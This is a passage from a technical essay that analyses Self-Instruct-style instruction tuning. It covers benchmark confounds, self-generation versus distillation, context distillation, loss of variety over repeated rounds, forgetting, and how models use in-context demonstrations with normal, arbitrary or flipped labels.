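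T5-LM's score of 25.7 also suggests that output length matters a great deal. Without demonstrations, T5-LM scored almost four times as high as GPT-3. But GPT-3 was well ahead with two demonstrations in the prompt, so it was hardly the less capable model. T5-LM may have scored higher simply because it wrote less. Wang, Mishra and colleagues limited T5 outputs to 128 tokens, and the Self-Instruct team may have kept that setting. If GPT-3 could have matched T5-LM's 25.7 under a similar limit, the gain from Self-Instruct would have been 14 points at most. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in many other ways.

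InstructGPT-001 is a closer comparison because it also started from GPT-3 and scored nearly the same as the Self-Instruct model. Without demonstrations, it led GPT-3 by 34.0 points. When Wang, Mishra and colleagues gave InstructGPT-001 and GPT-3 two demonstrations, InstructGPT-001 scored 52.1 and its lead shrank by about four-fifths, to 7.1 points. The two leads are not strictly comparable, because the test with demonstrations used a shorter limit of 128 tokens and only 20 inputs per task. Untuned GPT-3 with demonstrations also did better than the Self-Instruct model without them, so GPT-3 probably already had most of the ability that Self-Instruct brought out.

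Kung and Peng show that the form of an answer can greatly affect a model's score even when the model does stop generating. Only 65% of T0's answers to the benchmark's classification tasks were permitted labels. Forcing T0 to choose a permitted label, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 51.3% and its ROUGE-L over all tasks from 32.3 to 40.7.

Learning the format is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-3's zero-shot outputs were mostly irrelevant, according to Wang, Kordi and colleagues, so cutting them short would often have left a short irrelevant answer. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned on Self-Instruct-style data from a stronger model. On classification tasks its accuracy was 45.1%, barely above the 42.7% expected from picking labels at random. But on tasks that require free text, it scored 44.4 on ROUGE-L with the task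 definition and 34.8 without it, so it was clearly using the information in the definition. Alpaca's prompts included one demonstration, so this is not quite the same test, but the Self-Instruct model probably also learned more than brevity.

More recent evidence supports this. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, gives base models demonstrations so that formatting problems are not mistaken for missing knowledge. Instruction-tuned versions of the same three models still gave substantially better answers, although their formatting was only slightly better. They also tended to produce lists that were too short, so a model can learn to stop too early.

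Length is also a problem in the human ratings, because a valid answer followed by irrelevant text can get a C. In one example from the rating sheet, the task was to complete Einstein's saying that two things are infinite. The response "the universe and human stupidity" got a B, which counts as acceptable. Another response began with the same words but then repeated an unrelated quotation, and it got a C, which does not count as acceptable.

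Cutting GPT-3's original outputs at the first blank line and scoring them again would be a simple way to separate the effects. If the outputs no longer exist, repeating the experiment is harder. OpenAI's *davinci 002* page describes that model as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, so a new run might have to use a different model. The benchmark is still in use. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning to self-generated instructions, reports better zero-shot scores than Self-Instruct on the same 119 tasks. It gives only ROUGE-L scores, so some of that improvement could also come from answer length.

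### How much data was needed

Wang, Kordi and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller subsets of the data. Human ratings improved up to about 16,000 instructions, and the remaining 36,000 added little. The benchmark score stopped improving after a few hundred instructions.

Training GPT-3 on the 175 seed tasks alone was enough for 31.0% of its responses to be rated A. Using 300 times as many instructions raised this by 13.4 percentage points. The 175 examples probably couldn't teach GPT-3 much about the world, but they could certainly teach it to respond to an instruction with an answer.

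This fits what Wang, Kordi and colleagues believe about why the method works. They lean towards the view that a pretrained model, especially a large one, is already familiar with instructions and needs only a light adjustment, rather than the view that human feedback is essential because it teaches a model things that pretraining did not. They also expect the gains to be greatest on tasks that are common in the pretraining data, and warn that the method may be unreliable for unusual or creative instructions.

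The benchmark score leveled off much sooner than the ratings, possibly because short answers are quick to learn. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to give a label or a phrase and then stop. The user-style instructions call for emails, tables, code and outlines, each with its own conventions, so more training instructions could continue to improve the ratings for longer.

Alternatively, the instructions GPT-3 wrote may be too unlike research tasks to help any further. Higher benchmark scores were certainly possible. When Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained a smaller model on human-written tasks from the same collection, its score was still rising at 757 tasks, the most they had. I think both explanations are probably partly right, in that GPT-3's data quickly taught the general habit of answering, but the remaining points depended on the benchmark's particular conventions.

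The levelling off at 16,000 instructions probably has more to do with mistakes in GPT-3's outputs than with the number of tasks. When a stronger model rewrote the outputs without adding any instructions, the share of A ratings rose by 10 points.

### Overlap between the seeds and the tests

The seed tasks overlap little with the test tasks, on average 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the user-style set. If two instructions had ten words each, they would share about two words in the same order at the first figure and about three and a half at the second. If the seed tasks closely resembled the test tasks, the results would be weaker evidence of how the model handles new instructions.

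The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions average 57 words, while the seed instruction about positive, negative and mixed sentences has 11. Even if a 57-word definition contained all 11 words in order, the ROUGE-L score would be only $22/68$, or 0.32. A seed could therefore describe the same task as a definition and still score low. The comparison also covers only the 175 seeds, and some of the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 wrote may be closer to the tests.

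For the user-style instructions, I worry more about who wrote them than about shared words. The same research group wrote both the seeds and the test, each time trying to think of varied and interesting uses for a language model. GPT-3 then produced thousands of instructions in the style of those seeds. InstructGPT-001 had no such advantage, because OpenAI's data came from its own customers and contractors. The 5-point gap may therefore understate how far ahead InstructGPT-001 would be on requests from other people. The comparison with untuned GPT-3 is much safer, since a similar writing style is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

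### Both tests were zero-shot

None of these scores measures in-context learning, because the prompts contained no demonstrations. A tuned GPT-3 can do better with demonstrations than without them, as InstructGPT-001 does, but that model was trained on different data. If Self-Instruct had made GPT-3 worse at using demonstrations, neither test would have detected it.

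## Learning from one's own outputs and from a stronger model

GPT-3 learned more from the Self-Instruct data when a stronger model rewrote the answers, but it was then learning from another model's answers instead of its own. Self-generation and distillation are easy to confuse, because both can start from a few human-written tasks and end with thousands of instructions and answers. In self-generation, the same model writes the instructions and answers and is then trained on them, while in distillation a model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

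### Which methods are self-generation

Alpaca uses the Self-Instruct pipeline, but it is distillation because its training examples come from a different model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) traces the 52,000 examples to text-davinci-003, also called InstructGPT-003, which Wang and colleagues used to rewrite GPT-3's answers. Alpaca is the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, trained on these examples.

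Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) developed *Unnatural Instructions* at the same time as Self-Instruct, with even less human writing. They showed InstructGPT-002 three tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and had it write a fourth. Using five such sets of three, which took about an hour of human work, they generated 68,478 examples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these, so this is distillation too.

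Magpie, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no seed tasks. They gave an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible request and then answered it. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3 on these requests and answers. The two models are closely related, but only the one that wrote the data had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training.

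Sun and colleagues' Self-Align method trains a model on its own outputs. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA wrote instructions from the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks and 20 further prompts, then answered them with 16 written principles and five demonstrations in its prompt. For training, the team removed the principles and demonstrations and kept only the instructions and answers.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) is a mixed case, because it pairs model-written instructions with human-written answers. Li, Yu and colleagues took 502,000 passages from web pages and treated each as the answer to an unknown instruction. They used a LLaMA model to guess the instruction, after training it on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the answer.

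| Method | Source of instructions | Source of answers | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Self-Align | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B, with principles and demonstrations | LLaMA 65B |
| Instruction backtranslation | LLaMA, tuned on 3,200 human examples | Web pages | LLaMA |
| Unnatural Instructions | InstructGPT-002 | InstructGPT-002 | T5 11B |
| Alpaca | InstructGPT-003 | InstructGPT-003 | LLaMA 7B |
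| Magpie | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 8B, base |

Using a stronger model to generate data does not guarantee cleaner data. Honovich and colleagues checked 200 of their examples and found 56.5% fully correct, against 54% for Self-Instruct. When the instruction and input were sound, InstructGPT-002 answered correctly about 72% of the time, within the range of 68% to 76% estimated earlier for GPT-3. Different people checked the two datasets, which covered different tasks, so the two models may not be equally accurate.

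### Training a model to do without its prompt

A model can learn from its own answers because it wrote them under better conditions than it will have later. When GPT-3 wrote the training data, its prompt included solved tasks, but the trained model has to answer without them.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this kind of training context distillation. They had a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and they wanted the same behaviour without the prompt taking up context each time. Training on the conversations themselves would have had a different effect, which they illustrated with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. Training on the list instead teaches a model to predict more lists like it, but does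 not lead it to begin a new text with 64.

They therefore trained the model to imitate its own prompted behaviour. Let $p_0$ be the original model, $C$ the demonstrations, $I$ an instruction, $X$ its input and $y$ a possible answer. The trained model $p_\theta$ sees only $I$ and $X$. Averaged over instructions and inputs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,X)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid C,I,X)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid I,X)\big)\big]$$

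where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The loss is zero only when the two distributions agree. Askell and colleagues defined it for general text, and *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives a version averaged over task inputs, as here.

Take the sentence about the soup and the long wait. Suppose that with demonstrations GPT-3 gives "mixed" a probability of 0.7, "negative" 0.2 and "positive" 0.1. Without them it gives the three labels 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and spreads the other 0.8 over other text. The divergence is then

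$$0.7\ln 7+0.2\ln 4+0.1\ln 2\approx 1.71$$

Training lowers it by moving probability from the other text to the labels, in the proportions that the demonstrations produced.

Ordinary distillation works because the teacher and the student have different weights. In context distillation, the two start with the same weights and only their prompts differ, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context*. They tested context distillation on ten tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with an instruction-tuned T5 model. The model scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L when given a task description and four examples, two right and two wrong, but 9.0 when given only the input. After context distillation, it scored 34.7 on the input alone, so training had moved most of the prompt's benefit into the weights.

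The transfer is rarely perfect. In Askell and colleagues' experiment, contractors who chatted with both versions of the model preferred the one with the full prompt about 53% of the time.

### How close Self-Instruct comes

Self-Instruct fits this description fairly well. $C$ is the fixed set of solved seed tasks, which appears in the instance prompt but not in the training examples. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues used one answer per instance instead of GPT-3's probabilities.

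The two are related, because the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta\big)=-H(p_0)-\sum_y p_0(y\mid C,I,X)\log p_\theta(y\mid I,X)$$

The first part is the negative entropy of the prompted model's answers, which training cannot change. The second is the average loss of ordinary instruction tuning on answers sampled from the prompted model. Training on these answers therefore moves the weights in the right direction on average, but a single answer contains much less information than the full set of probabilities. Snell and colleagues rejected the single-answer method because it makes the gradients noisy, and compared probabilities token by token instead.

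GPT-3 wrote its answers at temperature 0, so they were not random samples. In the soup example, the training data would contain "mixed" and never the other labels. The loss is $-\ln p_\theta(\text{mixed})$, which is 0.36 when the trained model gives "mixed" the same probability as the prompted model, 0.7, and continues to fall as that probability approaches 1. The method therefore rewards more confidence than GPT-3 had when the demonstrations were in its prompt. The presence penalty and the filters move the data a little further from what the formula requires.

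Classification tasks depart from the formula altogether, because GPT-3 chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit. If $\pi(y)$ is the share of each label in the data, a model that fits the data well learns

$$p(y\mid X)=\frac{\pi(y)\,p_0(X\mid y,C)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,p_0(X\mid y',C)}$$

For classification tasks, which make up about a fifth of the instructions, Self-Instruct has GPT-3 generate a label first and then write an input to match it. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to predict which label GPT-3 probably wrote an input to match, which may differ from the label GPT-3 would have given that input. This could help if, for example, a model writes convincing complaints but is poor at recognising them.

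One experiment by Honovich and colleagues shows how much the demonstrations contribute. They generated 2,000 examples in three ways, trained T5 on each set, and tested it on validation tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions:

| Instructions and inputs from | Answers from | ROUGE-L after training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-002 | InstructGPT-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | InstructGPT-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

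The last row doesn't refute Self-Instruct, which also took its training data from GPT-3, because the two studies prompted GPT-3 for answers differently. Honovich and colleagues gave it the instruction, the input, any constraints on the output and the word "Output:", without a solved example. GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then ran on into repetition, and T5 learned to do the same. Wang and colleagues put solved tasks in the prompt and cut the text off where GPT-3 started another task. Training GPT-3 on answers it gave without demonstrations would only have reinforced what it already did, but training it on answers it gave with demonstrations taught it to do zero-shot what it could previously do few-shot.

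### Whether anything new enters

If a model only learns to imitate itself, it might seem that it cannot learn anything new. Information theory supports a limited version of this claim. Let $W$ stand for facts about the world, $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $S$ for the seed tasks and $F$ for the filters. Apart from chance, these determine the new weights $\theta_1$, so

$$I(W;\theta_1)\le I(W;\theta_0,S,F)$$

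where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. GPT-3 could not have learned the result of an election held after its pretraining, unless someone had put it in a seed task.

The seed tasks do add information, however, because they show what people consider a good request and a good answer. GPT-3 already learned a good deal from them alone. *SELF-GUIDE* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gave a model one instruction and up to three demonstrations, had it write more examples of the same task, and trained it on those. The model was Vicuna-7B, which had already learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT, so the self-generation came after distillation from ChatGPT. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 33.2% with the demonstrations in the prompt to 47.7% after this training. Training on the three human-written demonstrations alone reached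 45.0%, so the model's own examples added fairly little. They added more on four tasks with free-text answers, where the ROUGE-L score was 41.6 with the demonstrations in the prompt, 52.9 after training on the demonstrations alone, and 59.4 with *SELF-GUIDE*.

Filters can also add information, depending on what they check. The word-overlap filter in Self-Instruct does not check correctness. Li, Yu and colleagues had their model grade its guessed instructions on a five-point scale and kept about 42,000 of the 502,000 pairs. Adding more of the selected pairs made the model better at following instructions, but adding more pairs without this selection did not. The grader was LLaMA trained on the 3,200 human examples, so the filter applied a small amount of human judgement to a large amount of text.

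The inequality also doesn't cover what a model can do with the information it has. Anyone who knows the rules of addition has all the information needed to add two eight-digit numbers, but may still be unable to do it in one step. Snell and colleagues trained a small T5 model on 500 sums with the working written out. It then got 93% of eight-digit sums right when it wrote out its working, and none when it had to answer directly. They had it solve many more sums with working, removed the working, and trained it on the answers. This training added no new facts about numbers, but the model then got 95% of the sums right when answering directly.

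Generalising across tasks can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA did better on alignment benchmarks after training on its own answers than it had with the principles and demonstrations in its prompt. They suggest that training the model directly to produce such answers made the behaviour more general. A prompted model sometimes fails to follow part of its prompt, and if these failures are random, training on thousands of its answers will average out many of them.

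New facts can also come from the prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not seen in training. The model with the relevant article in its prompt then taught the same model without the article. The model answered none of the questions correctly before this training and 89% fully correctly after it, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers about the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-Instruct could have taught GPT-3 facts this way, but its prompts contained only seed tasks and GPT-3's own text.

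### What a stronger model adds

InstructGPT-003 rewrote the answers but left the instructions and inputs unchanged, so the 10-point gain in top ratings must have come from the new answers. In the experiment by Honovich and colleagues, the choice of model also mattered far more for the answers than for the instructions. But this was mostly because GPT-3 failed to stop generating text, a problem that Self-Instruct had largely dealt with.

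InstructGPT-003 could add information that GPT-3 lacked, including the preferences of the people who had compared its outputs. But some of the 10 points may reflect knowledge that GPT-3 had but did not use, because it wrote each answer without reasoning through it first.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, measured how much such working out can contribute. They generated questions with single, checkable answers and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer matched the generated one. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions:

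| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1 |
| Questions and answers written directly | 42.7 |
| Questions written directly, answers reasoned out | 49.5 |
| Questions and answers both reasoned out | 53.0 |
| The same, keeping only questions with consistent answers | 57.2 |

Reasoning about the answers added 6.8 points, and reasoning about the questions added another 3.5. For the last row, Yu and colleagues had the model solve each new question several times and discarded the question if the most common solution differed from the answer written with it. Training on the 2,926 of 5,000 questions that remained still added 4.2 points. Training on 893 questions that people had selected, with answers from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1, gave a score of only 44.6.

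Qwen3-4B, which wrote the data, is the post-trained version of the base model that learned from it, so these results do not come from strict self-generation. Yu and colleagues report the same ordering when the base model wrote the data itself, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning does not depend on having a stronger model write the data. The training also uses reinforcement learning, unlike Self-Instruct. The model produces its own solutions, and the generated answer is used only to choose which of them to reward, so a wrong answer has less effect on how the model writes.

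A stronger model is therefore one of several ways to get better answers, along with more time to think, repeated attempts and human text. Li, Yu and colleagues compared how fast a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA improved as they added data from different sources, by fitting

$$w=\alpha\log N+C$$

where $w$ is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against InstructGPT-003, $N$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant. Their own selected web answers had the highest $\alpha$, at 6.95. Answers to Alpaca's kind of instructions from GPT-4 had 5.40, and the original Alpaca data 1.99. The quality of the teacher seems to have mattered more than the use of distillation as such.

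### Losing variety over repeated rounds

A model that learns from its own text can become less varied each time. Suppose a model generates data at temperature $T$, learns to reproduce the data exactly, and generates the next set at the same temperature. After $k$ rounds, the probability of option $i$ is

$$p_i^{(k)}=\frac{p_i^{\,1/T^k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1/T^k}}$$

With four options at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, three rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and retraining on the samples change the probabilities to about 0.63, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. Even at a temperature of 1, rare options disappear by chance. An idea that comes up on average once in 50,000 instructions has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 50,000. If it is absent, a model that copies the set perfectly would never produce it.

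Self-Instruct avoids most of this because Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 only once and put mostly human-written instructions in each prompt. The overlap filter also removes close copies, but it cannot add instructions the model never writes. Wang and colleagues worry that repetition could amplify GPT-3's social biases, but they did not measure this.

*Unnatural Instructions* never feeds generated text back into the prompts. Among 200 generated examples, Honovich and colleagues counted 117 different tasks, 85 of which appeared only once, although they had expected many repetitions from just 15 starting examples. The inputs also resembled each other less than those in Super-NaturalInstructions. Their T5 model's performance improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, up to 64,000.

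Variety can also disappear in a single round of training. In *SELF-GUIDE*, Vicuna scored about 33% on two tasks built from the SICK dataset after training on its own examples. Zhao and colleagues also added up the differences between how often the model gave each label and how often it should have. The total was 1.33 on both tasks. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same one would score exactly this:

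$$\left|1-\tfrac13\right|+\tfrac13+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$$

So the model was almost certainly giving every example the same label. It had scored 51.3% on one of the two tasks before training, and that score also fell to 33.3% after training on the three human-written demonstrations alone. A tiny or unbalanced dataset can therefore cause this problem whether a person or a model writes it.

Repeated training need not have this effect if something outside the model anchors it. Li, Yu and colleagues trained their model twice, using the first version to select data for the second, but the answers came from the same web pages both times. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for lost variety by giving their model up to 128 attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solved at least once. A model that had only become more confident would gain on the first attempt but lose its lead as the number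 of attempts increased, whereas theirs kept its lead throughout.

### Whether self-generated data causes less forgetting

Training a model on new material often makes it worse at other things. Training it on its own outputs should in theory do less damage, because the model already assigns them high probability and its weights need only small changes.

Shenfeld and colleagues found support for this. For each training question, they used the model with a worked answer in its prompt as the teacher, and the same model without the worked answer as the student. The student wrote its own response, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. On science questions, tool use and medical questions, the model learned more than it did from ordinary training on the worked answers, and lost little of its general ability. When they taught one model the three skills in turn,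 it kept the earlier ones, while ordinary training gradually weakened them.

The method depends on in-context learning, because the teacher's quality depends on how well the model uses the worked answer. On the science questions, the method did worse than ordinary training with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with fourteen billion. It also took about four times as long. Some students copied their teacher's phrasing too closely and began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text.

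In Self-Instruct, by contrast, GPT-3 wrote all its answers before training, with the demonstrations in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tried training the student on stored answers from the prompted teacher on the tool-use task. This worked better than ordinary training, but not as well as training on the student's own answers.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, give stronger reasons for doubt. They taught instruction-tuned models new facts from 5,000 invented news passages. In one condition, the model first rephrased each passage in its own words and then trained on the result. In another, which they call DiSC, the model learned to predict each sentence without the preceding ones as it would have predicted it with them, which is a form of context distillation. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct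 were:

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Original passages | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| The model's own rephrasings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Original passages, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the last two rows, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate that taught the most facts while lowering the score on each of the three skills by no more than about five points. Those two rows are the fair comparison, and DiSC taught more with about the same amount of forgetting. The rephrasings did about as much damage as the original passages, but they did far more with Qwen3-8B, whose score for following instructions fell from 85.5 to 49.9 with the rephrasings and to 75.5 with the original passages.

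A model rephrases a passage with that passage in its prompt. Without the passage, the invented facts are as improbable to the model as before. In DiSC, by contrast, the model wrote none of the text but learned from its own probabilities. Preserving those probabilities may therefore matter more than who wrote the words. The distance between the old and new models does not consistently explain forgetting either. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that this distance correlated positively with forgetting in five of eight settings and negatively in the other three.

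By this account, Self-Instruct has no special protection against forgetting. It trains on single answers, as the rephrasing condition does, and GPT-3 wrote them with help that the trained model lacks. However, the answers contain few facts to which GPT-3 would assign a low probability, and the skills that declined most in these experiments were ones that the models had gained after pretraining. GPT-3 had no such skills, and its ability to use demonstrations came from pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found much less damage to abilities gained in pretraining, though they tested knowledge and reasoning rather than the use of demonstrations.

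When Snell and colleagues trained their instruction-tuned T5 to add without writing out the steps, they mixed 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions so that the model would not lose its ability to learn in context. Its score on Super-NaturalInstructions was 57 before the training and 58 after it.

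## Recognising a task and learning it from examples

Demonstrations can help a model in three ways, and instruction tuning may not affect them all in the same way. They can show the model which familiar task to do. They can teach it an input-label mapping (a rule linking inputs to outputs) that it could not get from the rest of the prompt. They can also get it to act against a semantic prior, which is the meaning it already associates with a label or task.

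*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation, where the prompt brings out something the model can already do, from in-context steerability, where new information in the prompt has to override the model's priors. For example, to write an email in a particular person's style, a model has to give up its usual style and follow the samples it is given.

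### One task, three sets of labels

Changing only the labels turns a single sentiment task into a test of each ability. Suppose the prompt contains the first two sentences below with their labels, and the model has to label the third:

| Sentence | Normal labels | Foo/bar labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| My train was late and the heating had failed. | negative | foo | positive |
| The new library is bright and quiet. | positive | bar | negative |
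| The soup was cold and we waited an hour for it. | negative | foo | positive |

With normal labels, the model only has to recognise that the task is sentiment classification. It can then label the third sentence correctly without checking which label went with which sentence. The words "foo" and "bar" don't indicate sentiment, so the model has to work out from the pairs that complaints are labelled "foo". With flipped labels, the model has to follow the pairs rather than the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative".

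We can compare this with an ideal learner that weighs up two rules, the normal one $N$ and the flipped one $F$. After seeing demonstrations $D$ with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, its odds in favour of the flipped rule are

$$\frac{P(F\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(N)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,F)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,N)}$$

Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against the flipped rule and assigns a 10% probability to any label being a mistake under either rule. Each flipped demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the flipped rule by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so seven demonstrations are enough to make that rule more likely. If the probability of a mistake is 40%, each demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and it takes 35 demonstrations. Language models don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows that a model could fail to follow flipped labels either because its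 prior is very strong or because it gives each demonstration little weight.

### Random labels do little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on a total of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave the models 16 demonstrations with randomly chosen labels. Compared with correct labels, random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

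Even demonstrations with only wrong labels were usually much better than no demonstrations. On multiple-choice tasks, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of correctly labelled demonstrations. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did clearly better than without demonstrations.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. When either the inputs or the labels were left out, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The models were evidently learning the kind of text, the possible answers and the answer format, all of which help them recognise the task.

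Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. But random labels are a weak test of whether models can learn this link. With two labels, about half of the random ones are right, so the evidence for the normal rule and the evidence for the flipped rule roughly cancel out. Even an ideal learner would fall back on its prior and give the normal answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can do well without the link, but not that they are unable to use one. Some effects were also larger than the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of sentences from financial news.

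Random labels made the least difference to MetaICL, which lost 0.1 to 0.9 points. MetaICL is GPT-2 trained further on many datasets, always with demonstrations in the prompt. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encouraged the model to rely on simple features such as the format and to ignore how inputs and labels are paired. This seems plausible, because when the labels in training have their usual meanings, a model can often predict them without learning from the pairs.

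### Learning new names for familiar classes

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p_\theta\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p_\theta\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

When a model only recognises a task, its prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. In task learning, the model uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

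Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. They used random labels to measure how well the models recognise a task, and arbitrary symbols, such as numbers or letters, to measure how well they learn one from examples. Because models tend to associate "0" with "negative", the researchers reassigned the symbols to the classes for each prompt. They also removed any wording that described the task.

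With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they were given, but the largest ones improved steadily. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with symbols than with random natural labels. Recognising a task and learning it therefore seem to be at least partly separate abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that the two compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

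However, a model that succeeds with "foo" and "bar" may not have learned a substantially new task. It could recognise that one group of sentences contains complaints and then learn that this group is called "foo". Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe it as perhaps an advanced form of task recognition.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, also tested models on a rule with no familiar meaning. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers, and its label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of the numbers exceeded a threshold. After 16 demonstrations per class, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. A standard statistical classifier did better than any of them. Large models can apparently learn an unfamiliar rule from a prompt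 to some extent, but they are much better at learning new names for familiar classes.

The two studies got different results for the full-size GPT-3, the base model used in Self-Instruct. Pan and colleagues found that after 16 demonstrations it did as well with arbitrary symbols as with normal labels, while Jerry Wei and colleagues found that it did much worse with symbols on many tasks. The studies used different datasets and prompts, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-3 also did no better than guessing on two of the datasets even with normal labels, so guessing may sometimes be enough to match its score with normal labels.

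### Why a low score can mean success

Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations but not in the answer key. In the example about cold soup, the key still has "negative", so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations and answers "positive" is marked wrong. If a model is 80% accurate with normal labels and then flips every answer, its accuracy falls to 20%.

We can also estimate how often a model follows the flipped rule. Suppose its accuracy is $a$ with normal labels, and that it applies the flipped rule to a share $q$ of the test items and the normal rule to the rest. If it always gives one of the two labels, its measured accuracy is

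$$A=(1-q)\,a+q\,(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a-A}{2a-1}$$

When $A$ is 50%, $q$ is one half, whatever the value of $a$. A score of 50% doesn't mean the model ignored the demonstrations, because then its score would have stayed at $a$. It may be following each rule about half the time, or it may be confused. Only a score clearly below 50% shows that the demonstrations have overridden the prior. Even such a score should be interpreted with some care, because a model also loses points when it gives an answer that is neither label. Jerry Wei and colleagues note that small models in particular sometimes did this.

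In their experiments, flipping all the labels cut the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula, it followed the flipped rule about 84% of the time. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. On this test, then, GPT-3, the base model that Self-Instruct started from, had little ability to override its priors, so tuning could not have reduced that ability much. The drop for text-davinci-002 shows that an instruction-tuned model can follow flipped labels well, but not that the tuning was the reason, since OpenAI had not disclosed whether the two models shared the same base.

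### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

For a cleaner comparison, Jerry Wei and colleagues used Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. They tested each model on 100 items per dataset. The tasks included classifying film reviews, recognising duplicate questions and detecting hate speech. The standard prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, written as plain inputs and outputs with no instruction.

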